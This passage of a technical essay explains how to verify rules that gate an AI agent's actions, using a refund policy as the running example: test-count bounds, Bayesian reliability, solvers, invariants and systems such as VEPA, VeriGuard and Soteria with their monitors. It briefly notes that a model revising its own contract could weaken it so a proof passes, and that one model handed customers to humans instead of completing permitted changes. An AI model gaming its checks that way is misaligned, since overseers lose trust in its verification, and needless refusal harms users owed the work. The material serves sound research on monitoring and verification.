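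Kaur's analysis explains why two tests can provide as much evidence as thousands. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how differently good and bad systems behave under the test. If a procedure provokes harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% on a safe one, one clean trial gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts when the harm is a 1-in-1,000 event. The 501-dollar request is an extreme case, because every rule without the limit fails it and P never does.

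To choose that request, the tester must know that members have a 500-dollar limit and that exactly 500 is still allowed. The tester must also set the other fields correctly, because on day 31, or for a non-member, both formulas block the 501-dollar refund and the test passes.

None of this knowledge can come from R. Many testing tools pick boundary values by reading the code under test, but 500 does not appear in R. A tool that combined R's own boundaries (30 and 31 days, 200 and 201 dollars) with every setting of the two yes-or-no fields would generate 16 records, and R and P agree on all of them. Adding 500 and 501 dollars from the policy gives 32 records, exactly one of which fails.

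If the tester can assume that a larger refund is never easier to get than a smaller one, a rule that allows 500 dollars and blocks 501 must be right about every amount for that customer on that day. That assumption could be false, because a language model could have written a strange exception, such as allowing any refund of exactly 777 dollars, which is not a boundary in the policy. It makes sense to run boundary tests for the mistakes that someone can anticipate and random tests for the others, but only the random tests support an estimate of the error rate.

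### Choosing the best of many rules

Passing every test is weaker evidence of a low error rate if the rule was chosen from several candidates because it passed. Suppose a language model drafts 25 refund rules, each with a different fault that gives it the same 1.06% error rate as R, and the shop runs them all on the same 300 uniformly drawn records. Each rule has a 4.1% chance of passing every test, so on average about one of the 25 will pass, and the shop will install it despite its 1.06% error rate.

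The standard correction adds up the chances for all candidates. If H is the set of candidate rules and |H| is their number, then

$$\Pr(\text{some rule with error rate above } \varepsilon \text{ passes all } n \text{ tests}) \le |H|(1-\varepsilon)^n \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

To keep this probability below δ, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a million possible rules, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, this is (13.8 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,680 clean cases. The required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching a million rules takes less than six times as many tests as checking one.

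| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean tests for one rule, fixed in advance | Clean tests for the best of a million rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 340 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,680 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 16,800 |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 59,900 | about 336,000 |

For Wen and colleagues' 17 household candidates, the correction raises the bound from 0.46% to about 0.9%. Even that may be too low, because the formula requires a set of candidates that does not depend on the test cases, and a language model wrote these rules after studying failures in the same tasks. |H| therefore has to count every rule the model might have written, and nobody knows that number.

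Fresh data avoids the problem. The shop can use its old cases however it likes to choose a rule, then test that rule once on 299 new ones. If the rule fails and someone repairs it, the repaired rule counts as a new candidate and needs another set of new cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a similar requirement for self-driving cars, where tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software.

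### Errors over many decisions

Ray's formula for missed attempts also shows how errors add up over a whole task. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 50 decisions is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%$$

If the errors are not independent, the share of runs with at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run contains more than one.

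Assuming independence is therefore fairly harmless when a single error can cause harm, but dangerous when harm requires several failures together. If two checks each miss 1% of bad refunds, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss 1 in 10,000. But if both checks read the same faulty membership database and miss the same refunds, the true figure is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that a hidden common cause can make the multiplied rate wrong in this way, even when each step alone shows the expected rate.

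To keep the chance of any error in a 50-decision run below 1%, each decision needs an error rate of about 0.02%. Demonstrating that rate takes about 14,900 error-free decisions. Alternatively, the shop can test 299 complete runs, which involves nearly the same number of decisions but doesn't require the decisions within a run to be independent.

### VEPA: activating rules as evidence accumulates

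A shop that keeps learning rules while its agent is at work must repeatedly decide whether a rule has enough evidence. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates this decision. A language model converts each action into a record with eight fields, such as the recipient, the data involved and the authorization. Each field takes its values from a fixed list. A rule consists of a set of conditions on these values and a verdict of allow or refuse.

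In each round, the system applies its current rules to a batch of new cases, receives the right verdicts for some of them (half, in the main experiments), and sorts those cases into failures and successes. A second language model proposes up to 30 edits to the rules, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge them. A program rejects invalid edits and scores the others on how well they repair the failures and how well they preserve the successes. The system ranks the edited versions by the lower of their two scores and keeps the top one.

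Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting rules "verified", meaning that every rule uses existing fields and values and that no record triggers both an allow rule and a refuse rule. The conflict check is a proof, because it covers every record that the fields can express. But it proves only that the rules are consistent, and consistent rules can all be wrong. R, written as two allow rules (one for small refunds and one for members), would pass.

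The check would reject the repair that leaves R in place and adds a block on refunds above 500 dollars, because the two rules conflict. The program returns the conflict to the language model, which can then narrow the rule for members. The program cannot determine which rule is wrong. If the fixed list of amounts had only "up to 200" and "over 200", no rule could express the 500-dollar limit.

A verified rule does not take effect immediately. Let q be the probability that the rule is wrong on a case it covers. Nguyen and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s cases that support the rule and c that contradict it, Bayes' theorem gives

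$$q \sim \text{Beta}(1 + c,\ 1 + s)$$

The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%. That takes 13 supporting cases with no contradictions, about 32 with one, and about 51 with two. The system recalculates after each round and withdraws a rule whose median rises above 5%. A rewritten rule starts again from the uniform prior, but the system immediately counts all past cases that the new version covers.

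Thirteen clean cases are weak evidence that a rule's error rate, q, is low. q is equally likely to be above or below the median, so there is still a 49% chance that the rule errs more than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on q from the same distribution is 19%. Being 95% confident that q is below 5% would take 58 clean cases. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose the median so that the rules would grow quickly when feedback is scarce, and that a deployment could set a stricter level.

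They also give two reasons why the real error rates may be higher than those the formula gives. First, the cases that support a rule may be the same ones that led the language model to write it, which is the selection problem again. Second, the system checks each rule after every round, so a bad rule has many chances to pass by luck. They suggest counting only feedback that arrives after a rule is written, which would avoid reusing the cases that prompted it but would activate rules more slowly.

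Withdrawal would not protect the shop from R either. Suppose the rule for members has 10,000 supporting cases when the first 750-dollar payment is discovered. One contradiction barely moves the median, and the rule would stay active until it had more than 500 contradictions. The shop would have to rely on the language model to notice the failure and rewrite the rule. A single error rate per rule doesn't reflect that some errors are much more expensive than others.

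Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three benchmarks of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, with 3,293 cases in total. They report F1 averaged over "allow" and "refuse" verdicts. F1 falls with both wrong and missed verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. On a mixed stream of all three benchmarks, VEPA's active rules scored 0.86 on the cases they covered. The best competing system, which stores its safety lessons as text for a language model to read, scored 0.80 on the same cases. When the researchers flipped 10% of the feedback labels at random, VEPA still led by 0.81 to 0.77. On the separate benchmarks, its rules covered 80% to 89% of new cases by the end. Its updates also made fewer previously correct verdicts wrong, 3.8% compared with 8.5% for that competitor.

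This is a real improvement, but irreversible payments need far higher reliability. The benchmarks contain about as many safe cases as unsafe ones, so an F1 of 0.86 corresponds to roughly one wrong verdict in seven, well above the 5% in the activation rule. The lenient median and the reuse of old cases would both produce such a gap, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The final F1 fell by 0.13 without the structural checks, by 0.04 when the search kept only the latest version instead of many, and by 0.03 when the system activated every verified rule at once without waiting for evidence. Consistency checks therefore helped more than waiting. But this comparison probably understates the value of waiting, because it counts every case without an active rule as an error, and a system that activates everything leaves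 fewer such cases.

### Very low error rates

Testing cannot establish the very low error rates that some systems need. Butler and Finelli made this argument for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A flight computer allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission must have a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

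They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before it was reliable enough, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But when other researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

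The vote that NOMOS takes over five drafts deserves the same suspicion, because one model writes all five.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in a test. A refund rule is such a system, since a computer can run it on a year's requests in moments. But they add that someone must still decide whether each answer is right. At one minute per case, labelling 59,900 refunds would take about 1,000 hours. If the specification exists as a program, it can label the cases automatically, but then the shop might as well check all 1,464,000 records, which would prove that the rule meets the specification.

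Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about its failure rate. Then the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

For t = t₀ this is one half, so after 300 refunds without an error, there is an even chance of at least one error in the next 300. Much more confidence than that has to come from something other than this record.

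A good track record for the method that produced the rule gives only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer again starts without an opinion, the probability that it succeeds the next time is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that it is sometimes better to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low error rate. They cite, for example, British guidance for nuclear plants under which safety-critical software could never be credited with fewer than one failure per 10,000 demands. In 2011 they added that they had never proposed such a limit for all systems, because what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

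### Combining tests with prior evidence

Bayesian methods can combine tests with other evidence, such as an analysis of the code, but the estimate depends on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this dependence. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method searches all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst result.

Caution of this kind can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a system that should have a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor specifies only a few features of that prior, the worst case requires between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on which features are specified.

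The most useful prior belief is that the software may have no faults at all. Unlike a flight computer's hardware, a refund rule can be exactly right. Let π be the assessor's probability that it is, and assume nothing about the error rate x if it isn't. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m cases are also clean is at least

$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-x)^{n+m}}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-x)^{n}}$$

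With π = 90% and 300 clean tests, the chance of an error in the next 300 cases is at most 2.6%, compared with about 50% for the observer with no opinion. Over the next 10,000 cases, it is at most 8.8%. Over an unlimited number of future cases, the bound rises to 10%, the prior probability of a fault, because the worst case is a fault so rare that the tests had almost no chance of finding it.

The tests therefore increase confidence in the near future, while confidence in later operation depends on the prior. A single observed failure rules out perfection, and with no other prior beliefs, the guaranteed probability of future operation without failures drops to zero. Correlated tests also weaken the results. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect, and they accept that extremely high reliability often remains unattainable.

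The result then depends on whether the 90% is justified. It would not have been justified for R, whatever the shop believed about its language model. A proof that the rule matches its specification would most directly support a high value of π, but it is hard to say how high. As Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

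## Proving that a rule satisfies its specification

Proving that the refund rule matches P would justify far more confidence than a test run with no failures, and it takes only a moment for a rule this small. The shop needs a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Z3 is a widely used example.

### Asking for a record that breaks the rule

R is sound if there is no record that R allows and P forbids. The shop therefore asks the solver to find one:

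$$D(x) \wedge R(x) \wedge \neg P(x)$$

D limits the search to possible records, with 0 to 365 days since arrival and 1 to 1,000 whole dollars. Without it, the solver might return an order that arrived −7 days ago.

The solver doesn't try the records one at a time. It simplifies the formula and splits it into cases, much as a person would. R and P have the same conditions on delivery and date, so they can differ only on amount and membership. P allows any amount up to 200 dollars, so a violation must be above that. Above 200 dollars, R allows only members, and P allows members up to 500. This leaves

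$$\text{delivered} \wedge \text{days} \le 30 \wedge \text{member} \wedge \text{amount} > 500$$

and the solver picks values that fit, such as a member claiming 501 dollars 12 days after delivery. Nobody has to trust the solver about this counterexample, because anyone can put the four values into both formulas and compare the verdicts.

Suppose a developer now adds the missing limit, but writes "below 500 dollars" instead of "at most 500":

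$$R_1 = \text{delivered} \wedge \text{days} \le 30 \wedge \big(\text{amount} \le 200 \vee (\text{member} \wedge \text{amount} < 500)\big)$$

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no record makes the formula true. This proves that R₁ is sound, because any violation would be such a record.

To check whether R₁ is fully permissive, the shop reverses the query:

$$D(x) \wedge \neg R_1(x) \wedge P(x)$$

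The solver returns a member claiming exactly 500 dollars. R₁ wrongly blocks 31 records, one for each day from 0 to 30. Once the developer changes "below" to "at most", both queries are unsatisfiable, and the rule agrees with P on every record in D. The shop should run both queries after every edit, since fixing one kind of error can introduce the other.

A solver can also answer "unknown" or run out of time. Neither result is a proof, because the search stopped before covering every case and a counterexample may remain. These results are unlikely with formulas as short as R and P, but common with larger ones. A script that reports success whenever the solver returns no counterexample would count a timeout as a proof, so it should accept only "unsatisfiable".

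### Repairing a rule from its counterexamples

A counterexample shows that a rule is wrong but not how to fix it. If a language model responds to the 501-dollar claim by adding "except when the amount is 501", the solver can return a claim for 502 dollars next, and fixing the rule one amount at a time would take 500 rounds.

Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. In its classic form, the program that proposes candidates stores every earlier counterexample and never proposes a rule that fails one of them. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that a language model doesn't guarantee this, since its next draft may repeat an old mistake. AutoCedar uses the loop to generate access policies in Cedar with a language model, and it checks every draft against the full specification instead of only the latest counterexample.

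Repairing a rule until it passes a weaker check establishes less. A validator, for example, checks whether a policy is well formed, and R is well formed. In *Reparo* (2026), language models wrote access policies based on the contents of software repositories, then repaired the ones that the policy language's validator rejected. After repair, the validators for all three languages accepted every policy by Claude Sonnet 5, but the policies' decisions still agreed less often with independently generated answers when a decision combined more conditions.

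### Running the rule on every record

The shop could also prove the repaired rule correct without a solver, by running it and P on all 1,464,000 records and counting the disagreements. The count is 15,500 for R and 0 for the repaired rule. A count of 0 is a proof as long as the run covers every record and the verdict depends on nothing outside the record, such as the time of day.

This method has two advantages over a solver. It produces the full list of wrong verdicts, which shows that all of R's errors involve members claiming more than 500 dollars. It also runs the same code as the gate, whereas a solver works on a translation of that code into logic.

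The drawback is that the number of records grows quickly. If the shop counts amounts in cents and adds a field for the total already refunded on the order, up to 1,000 dollars, there are about 14.6 trillion records. At 10 million records per second, the run would take 17 days. The solver's running time would barely change, because the formulas still compare each number with only a few limits.

The same observation can greatly reduce the number of records to test. R and P compare the number of days only with 30, and the amount only with 200 and 500, so they treat all amounts from 201 to 500 dollars the same way. The records therefore fall into 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 groups. Testing one record from each group proves whether R and P agree everywhere, and they disagree in exactly one group. This proof also requires showing that each group is uniform, which someone has to do by reading both formulas.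 If the rule also had an exception for refunds of 777 dollars, there would be more groups.

### Unlimited numbers and free text

If the shop removes the upper limit on amounts, no computer can try every record, but the solver still returns a result immediately. Given enough time, solvers can decide any formula that only adds and compares whole numbers. But no algorithm can decide every formula that also multiplies two unlimited whole numbers.

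The shop also has to represent numbers in the proof the way the program stores them. In mathematics whole numbers have no upper limit, but in many programs they do. Suppose the gate stores cents in signed 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. The shop has already refunded 1 cent on an order, and the agent proposes a refund of 2,147,483,647 cents. The sum wraps around to a large negative number, which is below any refund limit, so the gate allows a refund of more than 21 million dollars. This error would not show up in a proof that uses mathematical integers.

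*Schwarz* (2026) describes a system that guides a language model through such choices when it writes proofs about programs, including whether to use mathematical or machine integers. Formulas that summarize a whole list, such as the sum of all refunds on an order, are hard for solvers to handle, so the system has the model use ghost state instead. This is a variable that exists only in the proof, and the model updates it at each step of the program.

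Text is harder still because a solver can't determine whether "the lamp arrived cracked" describes damage, though it can handle a rule that compares a field with the exact word "damaged". The usual solution is abstraction, which means replacing something complicated with something simpler that covers every possibility. Here the shop could replace the customer's text with a yes-or-no field called "damaged" and prove the rule correct for both values. The proof would then hold for either interpretation of the text, but it wouldn't show which interpretation is correct.

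### Proofs about whole histories

Enforcing a limit on the total refunded per order requires tracking every earlier refund, and a history can be of any length. One approach, which *MANTRA* (2026) uses to validate tests of whether agents comply with policies, is to check all histories up to a fixed length. *MANTRA* writes out the effects of each tool call for a fixed number of steps, along with rules such as "check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker". The solver Z3 then looks for a conflict between the model of the tools and the compliance checks, and returns a concrete trace if it finds one. If it finds none, the proof covers only traces up to the chosen length. With a limit of five steps, the solver would miss a gate that loses its running total after the tenth refund.

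Induction covers histories of every length. The earlier argument that the running total s never exceeds 200 dollars was an induction, and a solver can check it with two queries. The solver searches first for a starting total above the limit, then for a single step that takes s past it. Both queries are unsatisfiable, meaning that no such starting total or step exists.

Induction can also fail when the property is true. Suppose the shop pays refunds only in instalments of 50 dollars, and its gate blocks further instalments once s is exactly 200. The total can never exceed 200, but the second query is

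$$s \le 200 \ \wedge\ s \neq 200 \ \wedge\ s + 50 > 200$$

and the solver returns s = 170. The gate would indeed allow a payment that brings the total to 220, but s can never be 170 in the first place. The remedy is to prove a stronger invariant, that s is at most 200 and also a multiple of 50. Now the solver finds no counterexample. The hard part of such proofs is often finding the extra condition.

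### Invariants guessed from past runs

One way to find such conditions is to look for what has always been true so far. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that infers likely invariants from a program's runs. Daikon has a list of templates, such as "x lies in a range", "x is no larger than y" and "x leaves remainder a when divided by b". It fills them in with the program's variables and drops each candidate at the first value that contradicts it. It then reports those that are unlikely to have survived by chance. After enough refunds, Daikon could infer that s is probably always a multiple of 50.

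A guess based on a finite set of runs has only been checked empirically, so it still needs a proof. In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) passed Daikon's guesses for 11 Java programs to a checker called ESC/Java, which confirmed 530 of 554, or 96%. Most of the other 24 were true, but ESC/Java could not verify them. Its confirmation is a little weaker than a proof because the checker ignores integer overflow and assumes that loops run at most once.

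The success rate depends heavily on the runs. Nimmer and Ernst had extended most of the programs' test suites to get these results. *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) describes a separate experiment in which they deliberately gave Daikon poor tests for three small programs, and only 37% to 83% of its guesses were correct. The paper also describes Houdini, a tool that needs no runs. Houdini starts with a very large set of guesses, many of which contradict each other, and repeatedly removes those that the checker can't confirm. More than 30% of its guesses remain.

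Wrong guesses can be useful too. Daikon once reported that a method in Java's standard library only received lists without empty entries. This led Nimmer and Ernst to discover that the method crashes on lists with empty entries. The tests had executed every line of the code without revealing the fault.

The same could happen with R. If the largest refund in the shop's log is 480 dollars, Daikon might guess that R never allows more than that. A solver would refute the guess with a counterexample, such as a member claiming 481 dollars, and a developer looking into it would see that R has no limit for members. A confirmed guess is less informative, because it describes what the program does, which may not be what the shop wants.

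### A game-playing rule that never lost in testing

Solvers can also check rules learned by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as "is the ball left of position 12?", which a solver can handle easily. VIPER lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It gives extra weight to situations where a wrong move would greatly reduce the expected reward.

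One of their tests used a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must stop a ball from getting past. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test runs. By the formula for clean test runs, that only supports a failure rate below about 5.8%.

Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree never loses. Positions and speeds are continuous, so nobody can enumerate them. They used an inductive argument instead: whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. If this is always true, the ball never gets past the paddle, however long the game lasts. As a formula,

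$$\psi = \Big(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \phi_t\Big) \wedge \psi_0 \Rightarrow \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} \psi_t$$

where $\phi_t$ describes how the ball and the paddle move in step t, and $\psi_t$ is true if the ball is in the upper half after step t. The tree satisfies this property if and only if ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two separate repairs, either adding a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer move in this situation or making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved that no counterexample remains after either repair. Each check took less than five seconds.

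Using a tree made this practical. In a separate test on the full Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could change a game position before the chosen move changed. This took under 3 seconds per position for a tree with 769 nodes. A solver for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They could not prove that any player wins the Atari version, because they had no mathematical description of how the game behaves. They proved that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

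Later work has changed the trees. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance as well as possible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that they can also grow too large for a person to follow. A solver may still be able to check such a tree, but a developer who gets a counterexample will have trouble finding the branch to repair.

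### How often plausible rules fail

Current language models rarely write a wrong rule in well-understood formal domains, but they do it often enough to matter. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 for rewrite rules for Halide, a programming language with a large set of hand-written ones. Rewrite rules let a compiler replace one expression with an equivalent one. Although the prompt stressed that every rule must be sound, a solver found that 36 of the 977 proposed rules (3.7%) were unsound.

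A compiler applies many rules together, and a single unsound one can make it treat unequal expressions as equal throughout a program. A random sample of 20 of the 977 rules would have about a 53% chance of including at least one unsound rule. The rate of unsound rules could be quite different for refund policies, because arithmetic identities are much more standardized than business rules.

Unsound rewrite rules often look right because they only lack a condition, as R does. Pal and colleagues give an example from a tool that improves the accuracy of numerical programs:

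$$a + b \ \rightarrow\ \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a - b}$$

This is correct unless a equals b, when the right side divides by zero. Experts wrote this rule, and the tool uses it without checking that a and b differ because the rule often helps. Pal and colleagues' own program generates a version that includes this condition.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a rule about trigonometric and exponential functions is sound, so Pal and colleagues kept only the rules they could derive from a trusted set. If the trusted rules are sound, so are the rules derived from them. The method also discards sound rules that it fails to derive, but that is better than keeping unsound ones when one bad rule can spoil the result.

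### Proofs about generated policy code

A gate's rule is usually a program rather than a formula, and the standard way to state what a program must do is a contract. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write both a Python function that allows or blocks an agent's actions and a contract for that function. For the refund rule, the contract could be

$$\{\,1 \le \text{amount} \le 1000\,\}\ \ v := \text{check}(x)\ \ \{\,v = \text{allow} \Rightarrow P(x)\,\}$$

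The left condition must hold before the function runs, and the right one must hold afterwards. VeriGuard first asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates ordinary tests and repairs the function until it passes them. Next, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error or counterexample and revises the function or the contract.

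A model that is allowed to revise the contract could make the proof succeed by weakening the contract until R satisfies it. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person must check that the contract reflects what the user wants.

The researchers tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2% of their ordinary tasks with it, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached 0% before they added the proof step, so the benchmark can't show how much the proof contributes to security.

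On a second benchmark, which tests whether web agents follow rules about who may do what, VeriGuard's verdicts were right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases. A verified function can still give a wrong verdict if the language model that fills in its arguments at run time gets one wrong. If the model treats "I've been shopping here for years" as proof of membership, the function applies the limit for members, as specified, to someone who isn't a member.

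*interwhen* (2026) takes a similar approach with Lean, a proof assistant. A language model first turns each policy rule into a specification, then writes a checker and a proof that the checker is consistent with the specification. In one example, the checker runs before an order is cancelled and decides whether the refund may go to the requested payment method. Again, the same model writes both the specification and the checker, so both can contain the same misreading of the policy.

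Proofs can also cover programs that call a language model. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each such call. The program samples an answer from the model and checks it against the contract. If the answer fails, the program tries again, and after too many failures it uses a fallback that provably meets the contract. In the shop's case, a model could propose a refund amount, the program could accept only amounts that P allows, and the fallback could refer the customer to staff.

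The verifier Dafny can then prove that the whole program meets its specification for every input, because the proof relies on the contracts and assumes nothing about the model. Retraining the model therefore doesn't invalidate the proof. Banerjee and colleagues report no violations in their experiments. Their agent passed 52.6% of the tasks on an airline customer service benchmark with a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also found that many programs satisfy their specification but perform very badly at the task, as a gate that blocks every refund would.

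### Proving a plan before the agent acts

A verified rule checks only one tool call at a time. Before the agent calls any tool, *Soteria* has it write a plan and proves that every way of following the plan complies with the policy.

The plan is a guarded transition system, which works like a flowchart. Each state is a stage of the task, and each transition leads to another state and can include a tool call. A guard is a condition that must hold before the transition can happen. For example, in one plan to cancel an airline reservation, the agent looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if that was at most 24 hours ago. This plan is wrong because the policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights.

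For each state s, Soteria builds a formula Σ(s) that covers all values the plan's variables could have at that point. It starts from the plan's inputs and moves along the transitions, adding each guard and whatever each tool guarantees about its result. Where several paths meet, it joins their formulas with "or". Soteria then generates verification conditions, which are formulas that must be true for the plan to be correct, and passes them to Dafny:

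- Every call meets the tool's precondition: $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$, where g is the guard and $P_a(v)$ is what tool a requires of its arguments v.
- The plan never gets stuck: $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \cdots \vee g_n$, where $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the guards on the transitions out of s. If the guards were "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would violate this condition.
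- The finished trace satisfies every policy rule. For this, Soteria adds ghost state that records each relevant call, its position in the sequence and where its arguments came from.

In the cancellation plan, the record of flight checks is empty when the plan ends, but the record of cancellations is not. Dafny therefore can't prove that a flight check precedes every cancellation, and Soteria rejects the plan. The language model gets up to eight attempts to repair it, and Dafny has 10 seconds for each state. If some conditions remain unproved after the last attempt, the agent uses the best partly verified plan. Plans can't contain loops, so the proofs don't need induction.

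Common procedures, such as issuing a refund, can be separate plans with their own contracts. Soteria verifies each one once, and larger plans then use it like a tool. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, this raised the share of plans that passed every check from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

In Soteria's normal mode, the agent receives the remaining steps of the verified plan as guidance but can still call any tool. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call, together with the trace so far, against the policy rules and blocks any call that would break one. The monitor needs no solver because it evaluates the rules on actual values.

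The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks (50 in airline service, 114 in retail and 43 in office and file work) with four language models. They wrote 98 policy rules with a language model's help, which took a few hours per benchmark. Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, while the best of the other systems complied fully in at most 93% of tasks. For the airline tasks, they also started from a plain plan and added the components one at a time, which shows where this result comes from:

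| Airline tasks | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks completed without a violation | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With reusable procedures as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented only a few violations, and nearly all of the improvement came from the monitor. Almost every plan passed verification once the procedures were reusable, so the agents must often have departed from their plans. The result of zero violations was close to guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations.

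The complete system also got more work done. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. Soteria completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the office and file tasks, though every alternative did worse with the same model. On the airline tasks, it beat the best alternative by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. But in five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three repairs, it averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for a competing monitor, a difference within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost 12.5 cents per airline task, compared with 3.1 cents for the agent alone.

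One rule in the office tasks requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. Like the requirement to confirm every payment, this is a liveness property, so a monitor can only detect a missing read at the end. But a verified plan includes this read on every path to a successful finish.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and limits the agent to the calls that the plan allows at that point. This mode has no monitor, so compliance depends on the proof and on the tools behaving as their contracts specify. It also blocks harmless extra calls, such as looking up a second reservation at the customer's request. That may be acceptable for a refund agent, which can look up a second order once it has finished with the first.

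## Proving how rules behave in an uncertain environment

A solver can prove that a refund rule gives the right verdict on every record, but it can't prove from the rule alone how often an agent that follows it will pay a customer twice. That also depends on the results of the agent's actions, and an action such as a bank transfer doesn't always have the same result. A proof about outcomes therefore needs a model of the agent's environment as well as the rule.

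The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and the action. A strategy is any way of choosing actions.

### A refund without a confirmation

Suppose the shop's agent has sent a refund, but the payment provider hasn't confirmed it. The request is pending and can end up either settled or paid twice. If the agent sends the money again, the first transfer may already have gone through. If the agent only checks the status, an impatient customer occasionally gets the money back through their bank as well.

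| Action while pending | Settled | Still pending | Paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the status | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Send again | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The shop wants the probability of paying twice to be at most 5%. Let x be this probability for an agent that always checks. Each check has a 2% chance of ending in a double payment and a 38% chance of returning the agent to where it started, so

$$x = 0.02 + 0.38x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.02}{0.62} \approx 3.2\%$$

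An agent that sends again immediately pays twice 10% of the time.

A rule list can leave the agent some choice. Write R(s) for the set of actions that the list allows in state s. The worst case is the highest probability of harm that any strategy can produce with those actions:

$$w(s) = \max_{a \in R(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, w(s')$$

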